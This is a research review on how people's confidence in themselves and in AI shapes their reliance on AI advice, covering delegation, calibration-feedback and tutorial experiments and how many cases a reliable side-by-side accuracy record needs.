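The best direct comparison suggests that people's confidence in themselves and their confidence in the AI predict their reliance on it about equally well. In the first experiment of *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, 200 Americans planned four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat, and could ask for a plan written by GPT-4. Before each event, they rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI on the same seven-point scale. In a statistical model that included both ratings, an increase of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of asking for advice by about 5.2, and the same increase in self-confidence divided them by about 5.4. When people did ask, both ratings also predicted how closely their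 plans matched the AI's text, but these effects were small.

This experiment also has limits. People asked for advice on 81% of the events, and because planning a camping trip has no single right answer, the researchers could not tell who had misjudged their accuracy. But they measured both beliefs in the same way and at the same time, before any advice, and neither belief clearly mattered more.

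None of these studies ran a conclusive experiment, which would need to change each belief separately. Researchers could randomly divide people into four groups, correct the first group's belief about their own ability, the second group's belief about the AI, both beliefs in the third group and neither in the fourth, and then compare how many wrong answers each group gave.

### Handing over the wrong cases

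A person can know roughly how accurate they are overall and still misjudge individual cases. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) give this explanation for a series of delegation experiments in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, which a journal published in 2022. Unlike someone taking advice, a person who delegates hands a case to the AI without seeing its answer, so there is never an open disagreement to settle.

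The task was to sort 100 photographs, with ten possible labels for each. An image-recognition system got 77 of them right, and the researchers told people who could delegate images to it how accurate it was. In the first experiment, which had 449 participants, people working alone were right 71.7% of the time and people who could delegate were right 74.0% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers then reversed the roles and had the AI pass to a person any image for which its own estimated chance of being right was below the average human accuracy. This combination was right 87.0% of the time, close to the 89.9% that would result if every image had gone to whichever of the two would label it correctly.

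People delegated sensibly among the easier images, giving the AI more of the ones that people working alone tended to get wrong. But among images that fewer than 70% of people could identify, how often they delegated an image was unrelated to its difficulty. They gave the AI images that half of people got right about as often as images that hardly anyone got right.

The researchers considered three explanations: people could not judge their own ability, did not know a good rule for delegating, or did not want to use the AI. To distinguish between these, they ran a second experiment with 453 people, who rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. The researchers advised another group to delegate every image they rated below 4, and the computer did this automatically for a third group.

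| Group | Images delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 34% | 77.5% |

People were willing to delegate once they had a rule, but delegating more than twice as many images raised accuracy by only 2 or 3 points. On difficult images, people's average certainty was unrelated to the share who were right. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lacked "metaknowledge", or knowledge of what they know. This could happen if most people mistook one breed of dog for a similar one and saw no reason to doubt themselves.

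The evidence is good but doesn't fully support that conclusion. In the free-choice group, people were right on 43% of the images they kept at certainty 1, and on 52%, 68% and 87% at certainties 2, 3 and 4. They knew a lot about when they were likely to be right, and could have used that knowledge to delegate more. They may also have been more reluctant to delegate than the researchers suggest, because people in the enforced group seem to have reported higher certainty than the others on some images, possibly to stop the computer from taking those images away.

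The AI was also less useful on the images that people found hard. If the best possible combination gets 89.9% and people alone get 71.7%, the AI was right on only about 64% of the images that people got wrong, not 77%. Overlapping errors, which better self-knowledge could not have fixed, therefore explain some of the delegation rule's disappointing result. People's poor judgment of difficult images is the most likely reason for much of the remaining large gap between the 77% that people reached with a rule and the 87% that the AI reached by delegating to them.

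### Calibration error and low skill

If misjudging their own ability makes people rely on AI badly, those with poorly calibrated confidence should rely on it worse. Ma and colleagues tested this in the first of their three studies by asking 94 people to predict from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 20 of these questions with advice from an AI that got 15 of them right. People with a higher expected calibration error (ECE) under-relied on the AI more (a correlation of 0.40) and also over-relied on it more (0.34).

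However, these correlations could appear even if confidence had no effect on reliance. Ma and colleagues count every wrong final answer as under-reliance if the AI was right and over-reliance if it was wrong, so a person who is bad at the task will score higher on both, whatever they do with the advice.

Imagine two people who ignore the AI and always say they are 75% confident. One is right 75% of the time and the other 55%, so the first has an ECE of zero and the second 0.20. If their errors are independent of the AI's, the first will have a wrong final answer on 25% of the questions the AI gets right and on 25% of those it gets wrong. For the second, both figures are 45%. The person with worse calibration therefore has more "under-reliance" and more "over-reliance", although neither person used the AI's advice.

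The correlation with over-reliance is a reason to suspect that skill is responsible. Overconfident people keep their own answers, which should make them reject wrong advice as well as right advice. So if most of the miscalibration in a group is overconfidence, it should go with more under-reliance and *less* over-reliance. When Cau and Spano used the same kind of income task, they classed nine in ten people as overconfident. A group with many underconfident people could produce both of Ma and colleagues' correlations without any effect of skill, but few people seem to be underconfident on the income task. Comparing people with equal unaided accuracy would help show whether skill is responsible.

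Ma and colleagues also looked at individual answers. When people disagreed with the AI, they made more final errors if they had been confident and wrong or unsure and right. This shows that people act on their confidence, but it doesn't show that they were badly calibrated, since even well-calibrated people are sometimes wrong when confident and right when unsure.

The same study gives some evidence about the other belief. The researchers showed 50 participants how confident the AI was in each prediction and did not show the other 44. Those who saw it under-relied more and over-relied less, with no significant change in accuracy. Information about the AI can therefore change how much people rely on it in a task where self-confidence also matters, although here it mainly replaced one kind of mistake with the other.

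### Other causes of bad reliance

The main competing explanation is that people misjudge the AI, especially after seeing it make a mistake. Fügener and colleagues describe experiments from 2015 in which Dietvorst and colleagues let people watch an algorithm make predictions. When the algorithm made errors, people lost much more confidence in it than in humans who made errors on the same task. This "algorithm aversion" could lead someone to reject an AI that they had correctly judged to be better a few minutes earlier. A person who had been making the right choice would then be like Ben in the table of imaginary users.

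It is unclear how often this happens. Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that people preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from other people on several prediction tasks. Fügener and colleagues also ran a version of their photograph experiment in which 141 people saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after every image. They delegated 12.4% of the images, compared with 12.0% in a group without feedback, so seeing the AI's mistakes did not make them delegate less. Seeing their own mistakes didn't persuade them to delegate more either, even though they were right only 54% of the time. At least half of them delegated no more than one or two images out of 100.

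Users can also rely on AI poorly without misjudging anyone's accuracy. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* defines automation bias as a tendency to take mental shortcuts when using automated systems and skip some of the usual critical thinking. Someone who accepts an AI's answer without thinking about the question has not compared their own accuracy with the AI's, so correcting either estimate may not change what they do.

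Saving effort can have the same result. In the event-planning experiment, the researchers secretly removed an important step from each of the AI's plans. That step appeared in 30% of the plans people wrote without advice but in only 15% of those they wrote with it. Neither their confidence in themselves nor their confidence in the AI predicted whether they included it. People chose whether to ask for advice, and those who did may have been less careful to begin with. Still, many of them seem to have copied the plan without checking it. Copying made some sense, because the plans written with advice covered twice as many of the steps in a model answer (55% against 27%).

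People can also ignore help because using it takes effort. Sieck and Arkes mention an aid for diagnosing heart disease that emergency doctors used on only 2.8% of patients once it was no longer compulsory. Such an aid may require doctors to collect extra information, and they may also think that using a formula is dehumanising or neglects their professional duty. Sieck and Arkes point out that if motives like these are the real cause, overconfidence may be just a convenient justification, and people who lose it will find another. This can be tested by lowering people's overconfidence and seeing whether they use an aid more, as they did in Sieck and Arkes's third experiment.

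Some people may stick to an answer simply because they have already given it. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, an experiment on advice from people and algorithms found that participants changed their minds in only 29.5% of the cases where the advice contradicted them, although they did so more often when they had been wrong. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports that people who had judged a pair of faces before seeing the AI's advice felt more confident when they rightly rejected bad advice than when they made errors. When they rightly accepted good advice, they felt no more confident than when they made errors. The researchers interpret this as scepticism towards advice that contradicts a judgment already made. The pattern may also reflect the difficulty of the cases, since people probably switch mostly when they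 were unsure to begin with. According to *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people also tend to discount others' advice because they cannot see the reasoning behind it, and the same applies to advice from an AI.

People's attachment to their own answers is a particular problem for this research because most of it uses two-stage decisions, in which people answer before they see the AI's advice and then decide whether to change their answer. Committing to an answer first may encourage people to defend it, which adds to under-reliance. It also makes them think about every question, which reduces automation bias and means that relying on the AI saves them little effort. Researchers need this method to measure self-confidence properly, but it probably makes self-confidence look more important than it is in everyday use, where people often see the AI's answer first.

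### Under-reliance and over-reliance

The claim that poor self-assessment causes bad reliance is more convincing for under-reliance. Many people are overconfident on the tasks in these experiments, which gives them a reason to reject advice they should take. The students in the juror experiment and the baseball fans had an accurate figure for the aid's performance and still neglected the aid. Lowering the students' overconfidence increased their use of the equation, which is better evidence that overconfidence is a cause than any of the correlations.

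Self-assessment can explain over-reliance only if people underestimate their own ability, like David in the table. Some do, and the chess players who blamed themselves for the AI's mistakes may be an example. Takayanagi and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. Among people who had disagreed with the AI, those with low self-confidence switched to its answer about equally often whether it was wrong (43%) or right (41%). Those with high self-confidence switched less often, 21% of the time when the AI was wrong and 28% when it was right.

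Takayanagi and colleagues use these figures to argue that "shaping" self-confidence could improve the performance of people working with AI by nearly 50%. They did not try to change anyone's confidence. Their estimate is the relative increase in acceptance of correct advice, from 28% among confident people to 41% among unsure ones. It holds only if confident people would behave like unsure ones once someone lowered their confidence. Even if they did, they would gain only about 13 right answers for every 100 disagreements in which the AI was right, and none where they already agreed with it.

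To get the full benefit, a system would also have to lower people's confidence only when the AI was right and raise it only when the AI was wrong. But a system that could detect when the AI was right or wrong could just give the right answer. Lowering everyone's confidence would raise acceptance of wrong advice by 22 points and of right advice by 13, so it would do more harm than good unless the AI was right in more than about 63% of disagreements.

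Over-reliance also has more causes unrelated to a person's opinion of their own ability, such as copying to save effort. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* suggests that a different kind of self-knowledge may matter. Among students working with ChatGPT, those who judged more accurately how much they had relied on it accepted less of its incorrect advice (a correlation of −0.44). This too is only a correlation, and knowing how much one has relied on an AI differs from knowing how well one would have done alone. When Ma and colleagues later improved people's calibration before giving them AI advice, under-reliance fell but over-reliance did not.

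## Showing users their own record beside the AI's

The most direct way to correct users' estimates is to have them answer a set of cases alone, have the AI answer the same cases, and show them both scores. Anna, the imaginary user who is right 60% of the time but believes she is right 80% of the time, might learn that she got 120 out of 200 cases right and the AI got 150. The scores correct her beliefs about both herself and the AI, so the designer does not have to find out first which belief is wrong. Ma and colleagues recommend collecting users' own predictions in a test phase before an AI system goes into use, and those predictions could also be used to calculate the users' scores.

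### Choosing the cases

The cases should be similar to those the user will see later, and they should be new to the AI. The equation in the juror experiment did 3 points worse on new people than on the people whose answers were used to build it. A current AI system may have been trained on publicly available cases, which would inflate its score in the same way.

Showing users their results on unusually hard cases can turn overconfidence into underconfidence. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) describes a 1987 experiment in which Arkes and colleagues gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. People who learned how badly they had done became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others remained overconfident. In a 1997 experiment by Stankov and Crawford, however, telling people the answers on a vocabulary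 test made them more overconfident, presumably because they thought they were doing better than they were.

The user and the AI should also answer the same cases, because two sets can differ in difficulty by chance. Sieck and Arkes found that students working without the equation got about 57% of jurors right in one part of their research and 62% in another, and they attributed the lower score to harder test cases. If the AI had answered one set and the user the other, that five-point gap would have looked like a difference in ability.

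### How many cases

A score on a limited number of cases is only an estimate of a person's accuracy. If the true accuracy is *p* and the person answers *n* cases, the score will fall within this distance of *p* about 95% of the time:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For someone who is right 70% of the time, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points with 20 cases and about 6 with 200. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

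The user mainly needs to know the difference between the two scores, which is harder to measure. When the user and the AI answer the same cases, only those that exactly one of them gets right help to show who is better. Suppose Anna and her AI, which is right 75% of the time, answer 20 cases. If their errors are independent, a typical result is that both are right on nine cases, only the AI on six, only Anna on three and neither on two. The AI scores 15 and Anna 12, but only nine cases help to show who is better, and they split six to three. Two equally accurate judges would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. Over 200 cases, the same proportions give a split of 60 to 30, and equally accurate judges would produce one at least that uneven only about 0.2% of the time.

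If *D* is the share of cases where exactly one of the two is right, the margin on the difference is

1.96 × √((D − (a − h)²) / n).

The table applies both formulas. The last column gives the chance that Anna will at least tie with the AI, even though the AI is 15 points more accurate.

| Cases | Margin on one score (true accuracy 70%) | Margin on the difference between Anna and the AI | Chance that Anna at least ties |
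|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 points | 29 points | 1 in 5 |
| 50 | 13 points | 18 points | 1 in 15 |
| 100 | 9 points | 13 points | 1 in 75 |
| 200 | 6 points | 9 points | less than 1 in 1,000 |

So with a 20-case record, one in five users like Anna would see apparent proof that they have no reason to defer to the AI. Short records are less likely to mislead when the AI is much better than the user. If the AI were right 95% of the time, Anna would match or beat it on 20 cases less than once in 300 attempts.

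A designer who can't collect more cases can combine each user's score with what is known about other users. Suppose users average 65%, and their true accuracies typically vary by about 8 points around that. On 20 cases, luck moves a score by about 11 points, so differences between users' scores reflect luck more than ability. The designer should then multiply the user's distance from the average by 8² / (8² + 11²), or roughly 0.35. Someone who scores 85% probably has a true accuracy of about 72%, which is slightly below that of an AI that is right 75% of the time, even though their raw score is above it.

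Breaking the record down by type of case takes even more cases. It can be worth it, because a person who is right 60% of the time overall may be right 90% of the time on a quarter of the questions, and should overrule the AI on those. But it takes about 47 cases of that type, or about 190 in all, just to get the margin of error on the difference down to 15 points, the size of the person's advantage over the AI. Splitting 200 cases into ten types would leave 20 of each, and some users would see strengths and weaknesses that they don't have.

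### The juror experiments

A designer also has to decide whether users should only look at the result or do something with it. Sieck and Arkes tried several versions across three experiments. In each experiment, people judged one block of jurors, received some kind of feedback and then judged a second block of 60 without feedback. Except in some comparison groups, they had the equation during the second block, and everyone who had it knew its 77% figure.

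The table shows how each type of feedback affected people who could use the equation. The figures are for the second block.

| Feedback | People in the experiment | Overconfidence without / with it | Jurors for whom people opened the equation's prediction, without / with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer after every juror | 114 | 12 / 11 points | 43% / 30% |
| Repeated questions about their own performance | 148 | 7 / 7 points | 28% / 44% |
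| A graph of their confidence and accuracy | the same 148 | 7 / 6 points | 33% / 38% |
| A graph, with questions to answer from memory | 75 | 10 / 6 points | 48% / 68% |

In the first experiment, half of the students learned each juror's true view as they worked through 120 jurors. This feedback did not significantly change their confidence, accuracy or use of the equation. But afterwards, they estimated that they had been right in 49% of the cases where they disagreed with the equation, compared with 61% for students without feedback. Sieck and Arkes suggest that people form a theory about each juror, such as that a very religious non-drinker must oppose assisted suicide, and find it just as persuasive when they know they have often been wrong.

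The second experiment came closer to a side-by-side record. The participants were students and university employees, each paid $10, and all learned the true answers during the first block. Half then saw bar graphs comparing their average confidence with their percentage of right answers. One graph covered all 120 jurors, one covered the jurors on whom the participant had agreed with the equation, and one covered those on whom they had disagreed. Since there were only two possible answers, the last graph also showed how often the equation had been right when they disagreed. For each graph, participants had to say whether they were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated while looking at it. The graphs had no significant effect on anything Sieck and Arkes measured in the second block.

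The same experiment also tested a simple prompt. Every 40 jurors, half of the participants had to say whether they had been right at least 50% of the time when they differed from the equation. These participants later opened the equation more often than the others but were just as overconfident. They may simply have got used to looking at it, since they had needed to do so often during the first block to answer the question.

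For their third experiment, Sieck and Arkes designed "enhanced" calibration feedback. After judging 60 jurors without seeing any answers, 38 students saw a graph of their average confidence and accuracy. The graph then disappeared, and they had to enter both figures from memory, say whether they were overconfident or underconfident, and say in which direction and by how much they should adjust their confidence. They could go back to the graph, but the computer did not let them continue until every answer was correct. Another 37 students did not get this feedback. Both groups then received the equation for the first time.

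The students who had worked with their results opened the equation's prediction for 68% of jurors, compared with 48% in the other group. Their answers matched the equation's 87% of the time, compared with 78% in the other group, and they were right about 68% of jurors, compared with 64%. All three differences were statistically significant. Since both groups had the same figure for the equation, this is good evidence that changing what people believe about themselves can change how much they use an aid.

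The feedback had less effect on the students' confidence. Average confidence in the second block was 74% in both groups, and overconfidence fell only because accuracy rose. Students who looked at the equation more often may have copied its confidence, which averaged 75%, so Sieck and Arkes ran a separate check with 54 people and no equation. The enhanced feedback lowered confidence from 74.6% to 71.1%, which was significant only on a one-sided test. These people were still right only 58% of the time, so most of their overconfidence remained. In the main experiment, students who received the feedback still thought they were right in 54% of their disagreements with the equation, but they were actually right in about 20%.

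It is also unclear which part of the enhanced feedback mattered. Sieck and Arkes expected people to remember figures they had to work with, which is plausible. But the third experiment differed from the second in other ways. Participants had not learned the true answers, had not seen a separate graph for disagreements and had never used the equation before. No experiment kept everything else the same while comparing looking at the graph with answering questions about it.

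Always following the equation would have made the students right about 74% of the time, and even the enhanced feedback closed less than half of the gap between their accuracy and that figure. Sieck and Arkes suggest that raising people's confidence in the equation, for example by having them write about why it is useful, may be more practical than lowering their confidence in themselves.

### Seeing the scores and ignoring them

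Some people still choose their own answers after seeing a clear comparison. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked at about 200 photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, for three-quarters of a second each. About half of the photographs contained a camouflaged soldier. The students said whether they had seen one and how confident they were before seeing the verdict of a computerised "contrast detector".

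At the end, some students learned how many errors they and the detector had made. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's on ten randomly selected photographs. Each correct answer earned 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Of the students who had learned that the detector was far better than they were, 81% chose their own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

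A short record can't explain these choices, because 200 trials are enough to show a difference that large. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), describe several mistakes that could explain them. Some people don't notice that they have a choice. Others misjudge how useful the automation is, or how well they can do without it, which is an "appraisal error". Still others know which option is worse and choose it anyway, which is an "action error", later renamed an "intent error" by the same researchers. Showing users both scores can correct an appraisal error, but someone making an intent error already knows what the scores show.

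The soldier experiments suggest that intent errors are common, though they don't prove it. When the students explained their choice in writing, 23% said they trusted the detector less than they trusted themselves. Some of them may have doubted the error counts or expected to do better next time, which would be appraisal errors. Students also lost little by relying on themselves. Someone who gets eight photographs out of ten right, with a detector that gets nine right, gives up an average of 50 cents in coupons and may find that acceptable. To tell the two errors apart, an experimenter could ask people, just before they choose, how many of the next ten they expect to get right and how many they expect the detector to get right. Anyone who gives the detector the higher number and then rejects it is making an intent error.

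People may also divide work with an AI in ways that have little to do with who is more accurate. *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation* (2019), a study of an alarm system, found that feedback improved overall performance in only one condition. Its results did not support the idea that people misuse automation because they wrongly compare their confidence in themselves with their trust in the system. The researchers suggest that users instead treat the system as a teammate and wrongly split the work with it, without settling who is responsible for what. If they are right, better feedback would not help unless users also received a rule for acting on it.

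The order of events also mattered. In a related experiment, Dzindolet and colleagues showed students the detector's verdict before they answered and told them it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. These students made errors on 27% of the photographs the detector got wrong and 13% of those it got right, and the pattern was similar at all three levels of accuracy. Dzindolet and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. The students gave no first answer, so we can't tell how often the detector changed their minds, but the results are a reason not to assume that people will use an accuracy figure just because they have it.

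### Lower confidence in every answer

A record can correct a user's overall confidence without helping them recognise their mistakes. Stone and Opel tested this with 84 students who knew little about art history. The students looked at 100 slides of artworks and gave the probability that each came from the later of two periods. They then received one of two kinds of training, or none, and judged 100 new slides.

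In one group, 29 students each saw a graph comparing their stated probabilities with the results. An experimenter spent two to five minutes explaining each student's graph, with particular advice on avoiding extreme probabilities, and asked the student to repeat the main points. The students kept their graphs during the second test. Another 30 students had a half-hour lecture on the features of each period, and 25 did an unrelated task. The table shows the results for the harder slides before and after training.

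| Training | Overconfidence | Discrimination index | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal record | 19 → 11 points | 0.048 → 0.039 | 56% → 58% |
| Art history lecture | 18 → 18 points | 0.054 → 0.092 | 57% → 71% |
| None | 19 → 17 points | 0.055 → 0.056 | 58% → 60% |

The discrimination index measures how well a student's probabilities separated works from the two periods. It ranges from 0, if the probabilities don't separate them at all, to 0.25. The personal record reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination. The lecture improved discrimination without reducing overconfidence, and on the easier slides it raised overconfidence from 4 to 11 points, probably because students thought they had learned more than they had.

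The students who had seen their records mostly stopped using probabilities near 0% and 100%. This made them less overconfident but gave them no new way to tell which slides they were getting wrong. Telling people how well they discriminate does not seem to help either. In a 1992 experiment by Benson and Önkal, which Stone and Opel describe, people who received feedback on their discrimination scores while predicting football games did not improve on any measure.

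When people become less confident in general, they accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice. This was still worthwhile in the juror experiment because the equation was right in most disagreements. Sieck and Arkes's enhanced feedback also did not make students better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In both groups, students were only about 5 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so they would have done best to follow the equation every time. When a user is better than the AI on many cases, a single pair of totals could lead them to give up good answers along with bad ones. A breakdown by type of case might prevent this by showing users where they are weak, but none of these experiments tested one.

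The reduction in overconfidence may also be temporary. Stone and Opel trained and tested their students in the same two-hour session. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, note that in earlier studies the benefits of training faded over time and carried over poorly to other tasks. But in their own study, in which 2,860 people predicted world events over three years in a tournament sponsored by the US government, about an hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year. This training, however, taught general methods, such as checking how often similar events had happened before, and did not show people their own records. The forecasters were also only about 3 points overconfident on average, far less than the students in the juror experiments.

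One long session may be enough, at least to improve calibration. In a 1980 experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, people answered up to 11 sets of 200 questions and discussed their results with an experimenter after each set. Their calibration improved after the first set but changed little after later ones. A designer who collects 200 cases to get a reliable comparison would therefore also give users about as much practice as these people needed.

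### Experiments with newer systems

No recent experiment seems to have repeated Sieck and Arkes's third study with a current AI system, or compared people who see both their own score and the AI's with people who see only one. In newer studies, users mostly get information about the AI, or see the right answers and have to track for themselves how often they and the AI were right.

Telling users only about the AI has had mixed results. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports large experiments in which people's trust in a model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they saw in practice. He and Buijsman used analogies to explain an AI's stated accuracy to people predicting whether borrowers would repay loans. The analogies made the figure easier to understand but were not enough to make people rely on the AI appropriately. He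 and Buijsman suspect that people under-relied on it because they overestimated their own ability, an error that showing users their own scores would address. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested.

Telling users the right answers has also worked in some experiments and failed in others. It did not increase delegation in Fügener and colleagues' photograph experiment. In *Calibrating Users’ Mental Models for Delegation to AI*, Taudien, Fuegener and colleagues (2022) gave 560 people feedback on outcomes, the AI's certainty about each case, both or neither. Giving them both could improve delegation and joint performance. This may be because people could use the certainty scores to decide which cases to hand over, which they can't do with feedback on past cases alone.

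The most recent evidence comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), in which students talked to AI assistants that argued for true or false answers. When students received feedback after each conversation, their reliance gradually came to depend on how helpful the assistant had been. In a second experiment, which recruited 144 students and gave them no feedback, reliance did not change systematically as the conversations went on. Users who never learn the right answers therefore can't be expected to work out an assistant's record, or their own, from experience. To build a side-by-side record, someone has to supply cases with known answers, which is easier for loans that have already been repaid than for most of the questions people ask an assistant.

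## Tutorials that show users their mistakes

People who see only their score learn how many answers they got wrong but not why, so they may still find their reasoning convincing. A tutorial can go through the mistakes one at a time. He and colleagues tested one in the main experiment on correcting the Dunning-Kruger pattern in people who work with AI. They concluded that it was highly effective at correcting self-assessment, and that it helped people who overestimated themselves but could hurt those who underestimated themselves. Their data give little support for these conclusions, mainly because people who did not get the tutorial improved about as much.

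### The logic-question experiment

The 249 participants answered multiple-choice questions about short arguments. In one, a physician argues that people in their country get fewer ulcers than people in two similar countries, because prescriptions for ulcer medicine are much rarer in the physician's country. Participants had to choose which of four facts would most strengthen the argument. They answered alone, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer, which earned them £0.10 if it was right.

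Participants answered six questions, then four, then another six. After each batch of six, they estimated how many of their final answers were right. Half of the participants got feedback on the middle four, which served as the tutorial, and the others answered the same four without feedback. Half of each group also saw highlights on the phrases that most influenced a language model trained on such questions. The highlights had no clear benefit, and only 28% of the people who saw them rated them helpful.

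*Knowing Better Than the AI* (Kuiper, 2022), a master's thesis on the same data, explains that the researchers simulated the AI's advice, making it right on four questions in each batch of six and choosing at random which two it got wrong. People were right 41% of the time on their own and 57% with advice, but they would have reached 67% by always following it. If their errors were independent of the AI's, only the AI was right on about 39% of the questions and only the person on about 14%. Most people therefore stood to gain by following the advice more often.

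### Contrastive explanations

He and colleagues expected that people might trust their own judgment too much to accept a correct answer without a reason. This is plausible, since the students in the juror experiment stayed just as confident after learning the true answer 120 times. The tutorial therefore used contrastive explanations, which cover both why the right answer is right and why the person's choice is wrong. For example, someone who thought better record-keeping would best support the physician's argument would learn why it helps less than the fact that ulcer patients in all three countries are equally likely to get a prescription. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand because they knew of no tool that could produce persuasive enough ones. People who had answered correctly were only told that they were right.

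Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) describe the theory behind this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Someone who asks "why P?" usually means "why P rather than Q?", where Q is the answer they expected. An explanation that covers only the difference between P and Q is shorter and directly addresses what the person misunderstood.

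Their own experiment, in which 628 people chose exercise recommendations, suggests that people can learn from such explanations. Some participants saw the AI's choice compared with the choice a model predicted a typical person would make, while others saw an ordinary list of reasons for the AI's choice. The comparison improved people's later unaided decisions more than the list did, without making their AI-assisted decisions less accurate. Asking people for their own answer first, and then contrasting the AI's choice with it, did not significantly change how much they learned, but it left them feeling less competent and less autonomous.

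Buçinca and colleagues studied skill rather than self-assessment. A contrastive tutorial could make people more accurate by teaching them the task, even if it didn't correct their judgment of their own ability. The logic-question experiment also had no group given the right answers without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations helped people accept that they were wrong.

### Results before and after the tutorial

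In the first batch, 101 people overestimated their score, 76 estimated it correctly and 72 underestimated it. When they disagreed with the AI, the overestimators switched to its answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% for people who estimated correctly. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched 27% of the time, compared with 58% for the accurate group. They finished with 45% of their answers right, compared with 61% for the accurate group and 72% for the underestimators.

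These differences do not show that the overestimators rejected good advice because they thought highly of themselves, since rejecting good advice also lowers the score used to classify them. The participants' opinions of themselves also differed much less than their scores. When Kuiper compared the lowest scorers, the highest scorers and the whole sample, each group on average placed itself between 53 and 60 on a scale from 0 (the worst participant) to 100 (the best).

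Among the 87 people who misjudged their first score and then got the tutorial, the average error in estimating their score fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14, a statistically significant change. The table shows what happened to their decisions.

| | 50 overestimators, before → after | 37 underestimators, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 46% → 51% | 73% → 55% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 31% → 36% | 47% → 48% |
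| Final accuracy after disagreeing | 27% → 41% | 68% → 44% |
| Took correct advice when wrong | 24% → 36% | 68% → 45% |
| Kept a right answer when the advice was wrong | 29% → 52% | 72% → 30% |

Because they were testing four hypotheses, He and colleagues required a p-value below 0.0125 instead of the usual 0.05. None of the overestimators' gains met this standard, although the gain in their accuracy after disagreeing came very close (p = 0.013). The underestimators' losses met it. Average trust in the AI barely changed, from 3.00 to 3.02 on a five-point scale.

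He and colleagues also report that better self-assessment "accounted for" 59% of the improvement in the overestimators' accuracy. They base this on a correlation of −0.77 between the change in people's overestimation and the change in their accuracy. But overestimation here is a person's estimate minus their score, so if the score rises by one question and the estimate stays the same, overestimation automatically falls by one. The correlation would be about −0.71 even if people's estimates were random numbers that varied as much as their scores. The result is therefore no evidence that correcting people's self-assessment improved their answers.

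### People who did not get the tutorial

The researchers formed the two groups using scores from the first batch, so regression to the mean would bring the groups closer even without a tutorial. The groups started 27 points apart in accuracy and finished 4 points apart, as one would expect if most of the original difference was luck.

The 2023 paper does not compare these people with similar people who did not get the tutorial. Kuiper's thesis does, but it groups overestimators and underestimators together. The table covers everyone who misjudged their first score.

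| Second batch | Tutorial (87 people) | No tutorial (86 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated score | 1.14 questions | 1.22 questions |
| Improvement since the first batch | 0.53 questions | 0.47 questions |
| Final accuracy | 53% | 57% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 41% | 49% |
| Took correct advice when wrong | 40% | 52% |

About nine-tenths of the improvement in self-assessment also happened without the tutorial, and the remaining difference could easily be chance (p = 0.76). Kuiper concluded that it was unclear whether the tutorial or general practice caused the improvement. Regression to the mean could also have caused it. The 2023 paper, which Kuiper co-wrote, nevertheless calls the tutorial "highly effective" at correcting self-assessment.

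The people who got the tutorial were also slightly less accurate in the second batch. Given the size of the groups, the true effect on accuracy probably lies between a loss of 10 percentage points and a gain of 2. They also took less correct advice (p = 0.044), although both groups had taken about 43% of it in the first batch. That difference does not meet the study's standard for significance, and neither do the differences He and colleagues found when they compared all 249 participants (p = 0.031 for taking correct advice and p = 0.050 for switching). These differences may all be due to chance, but the ones Kuiper found go in the wrong direction for a tutorial meant to reduce under-reliance.

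The difference in final trust did meet the standard. People who got the tutorial ended with an average trust of 3.02, compared with 3.32 for everyone else (p = 0.0085). Trust had not fallen among people who got the tutorial, so the others either came to trust the AI more or had trusted it more from the start. Kuiper suggests that people may have found the tutorial tedious. They may also have trusted the AI less because they had seen it make mistakes.

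The groups in this comparison may have differed in who signed up, because the researchers filled them one after another instead of assigning participants at random. Such differences could have hidden a benefit or created the appearance of harm.

He et al. suggest that the tutorial had no overall effect because its benefits for overestimators cancelled out its harm to underestimators. But regression to the mean would produce the same two changes even without the tutorial. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to compare overestimators who got the tutorial with those who didn't, and do the same for underestimators. The data are public, so this would not require a new experiment.

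The study is still useful as a test of a short tutorial. Working through four questions with detailed explanations did not measurably improve people's self-assessment beyond any change that occurred without the tutorial, and a large gain in accuracy is unlikely. But participants estimated their scores after taking advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether the tutorial changed their opinion of their unaided ability.

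### Possible harm to underestimators

He et al. offer two explanations for the underestimators' decline. The tutorial may have made them overconfident by showing them they were better than they thought, or they may have lost trust in the AI after seeing it make mistakes. The AI gave wrong advice on two of the four tutorial questions, so it looked less accurate there than in the main task, where it was wrong on a third of the questions.

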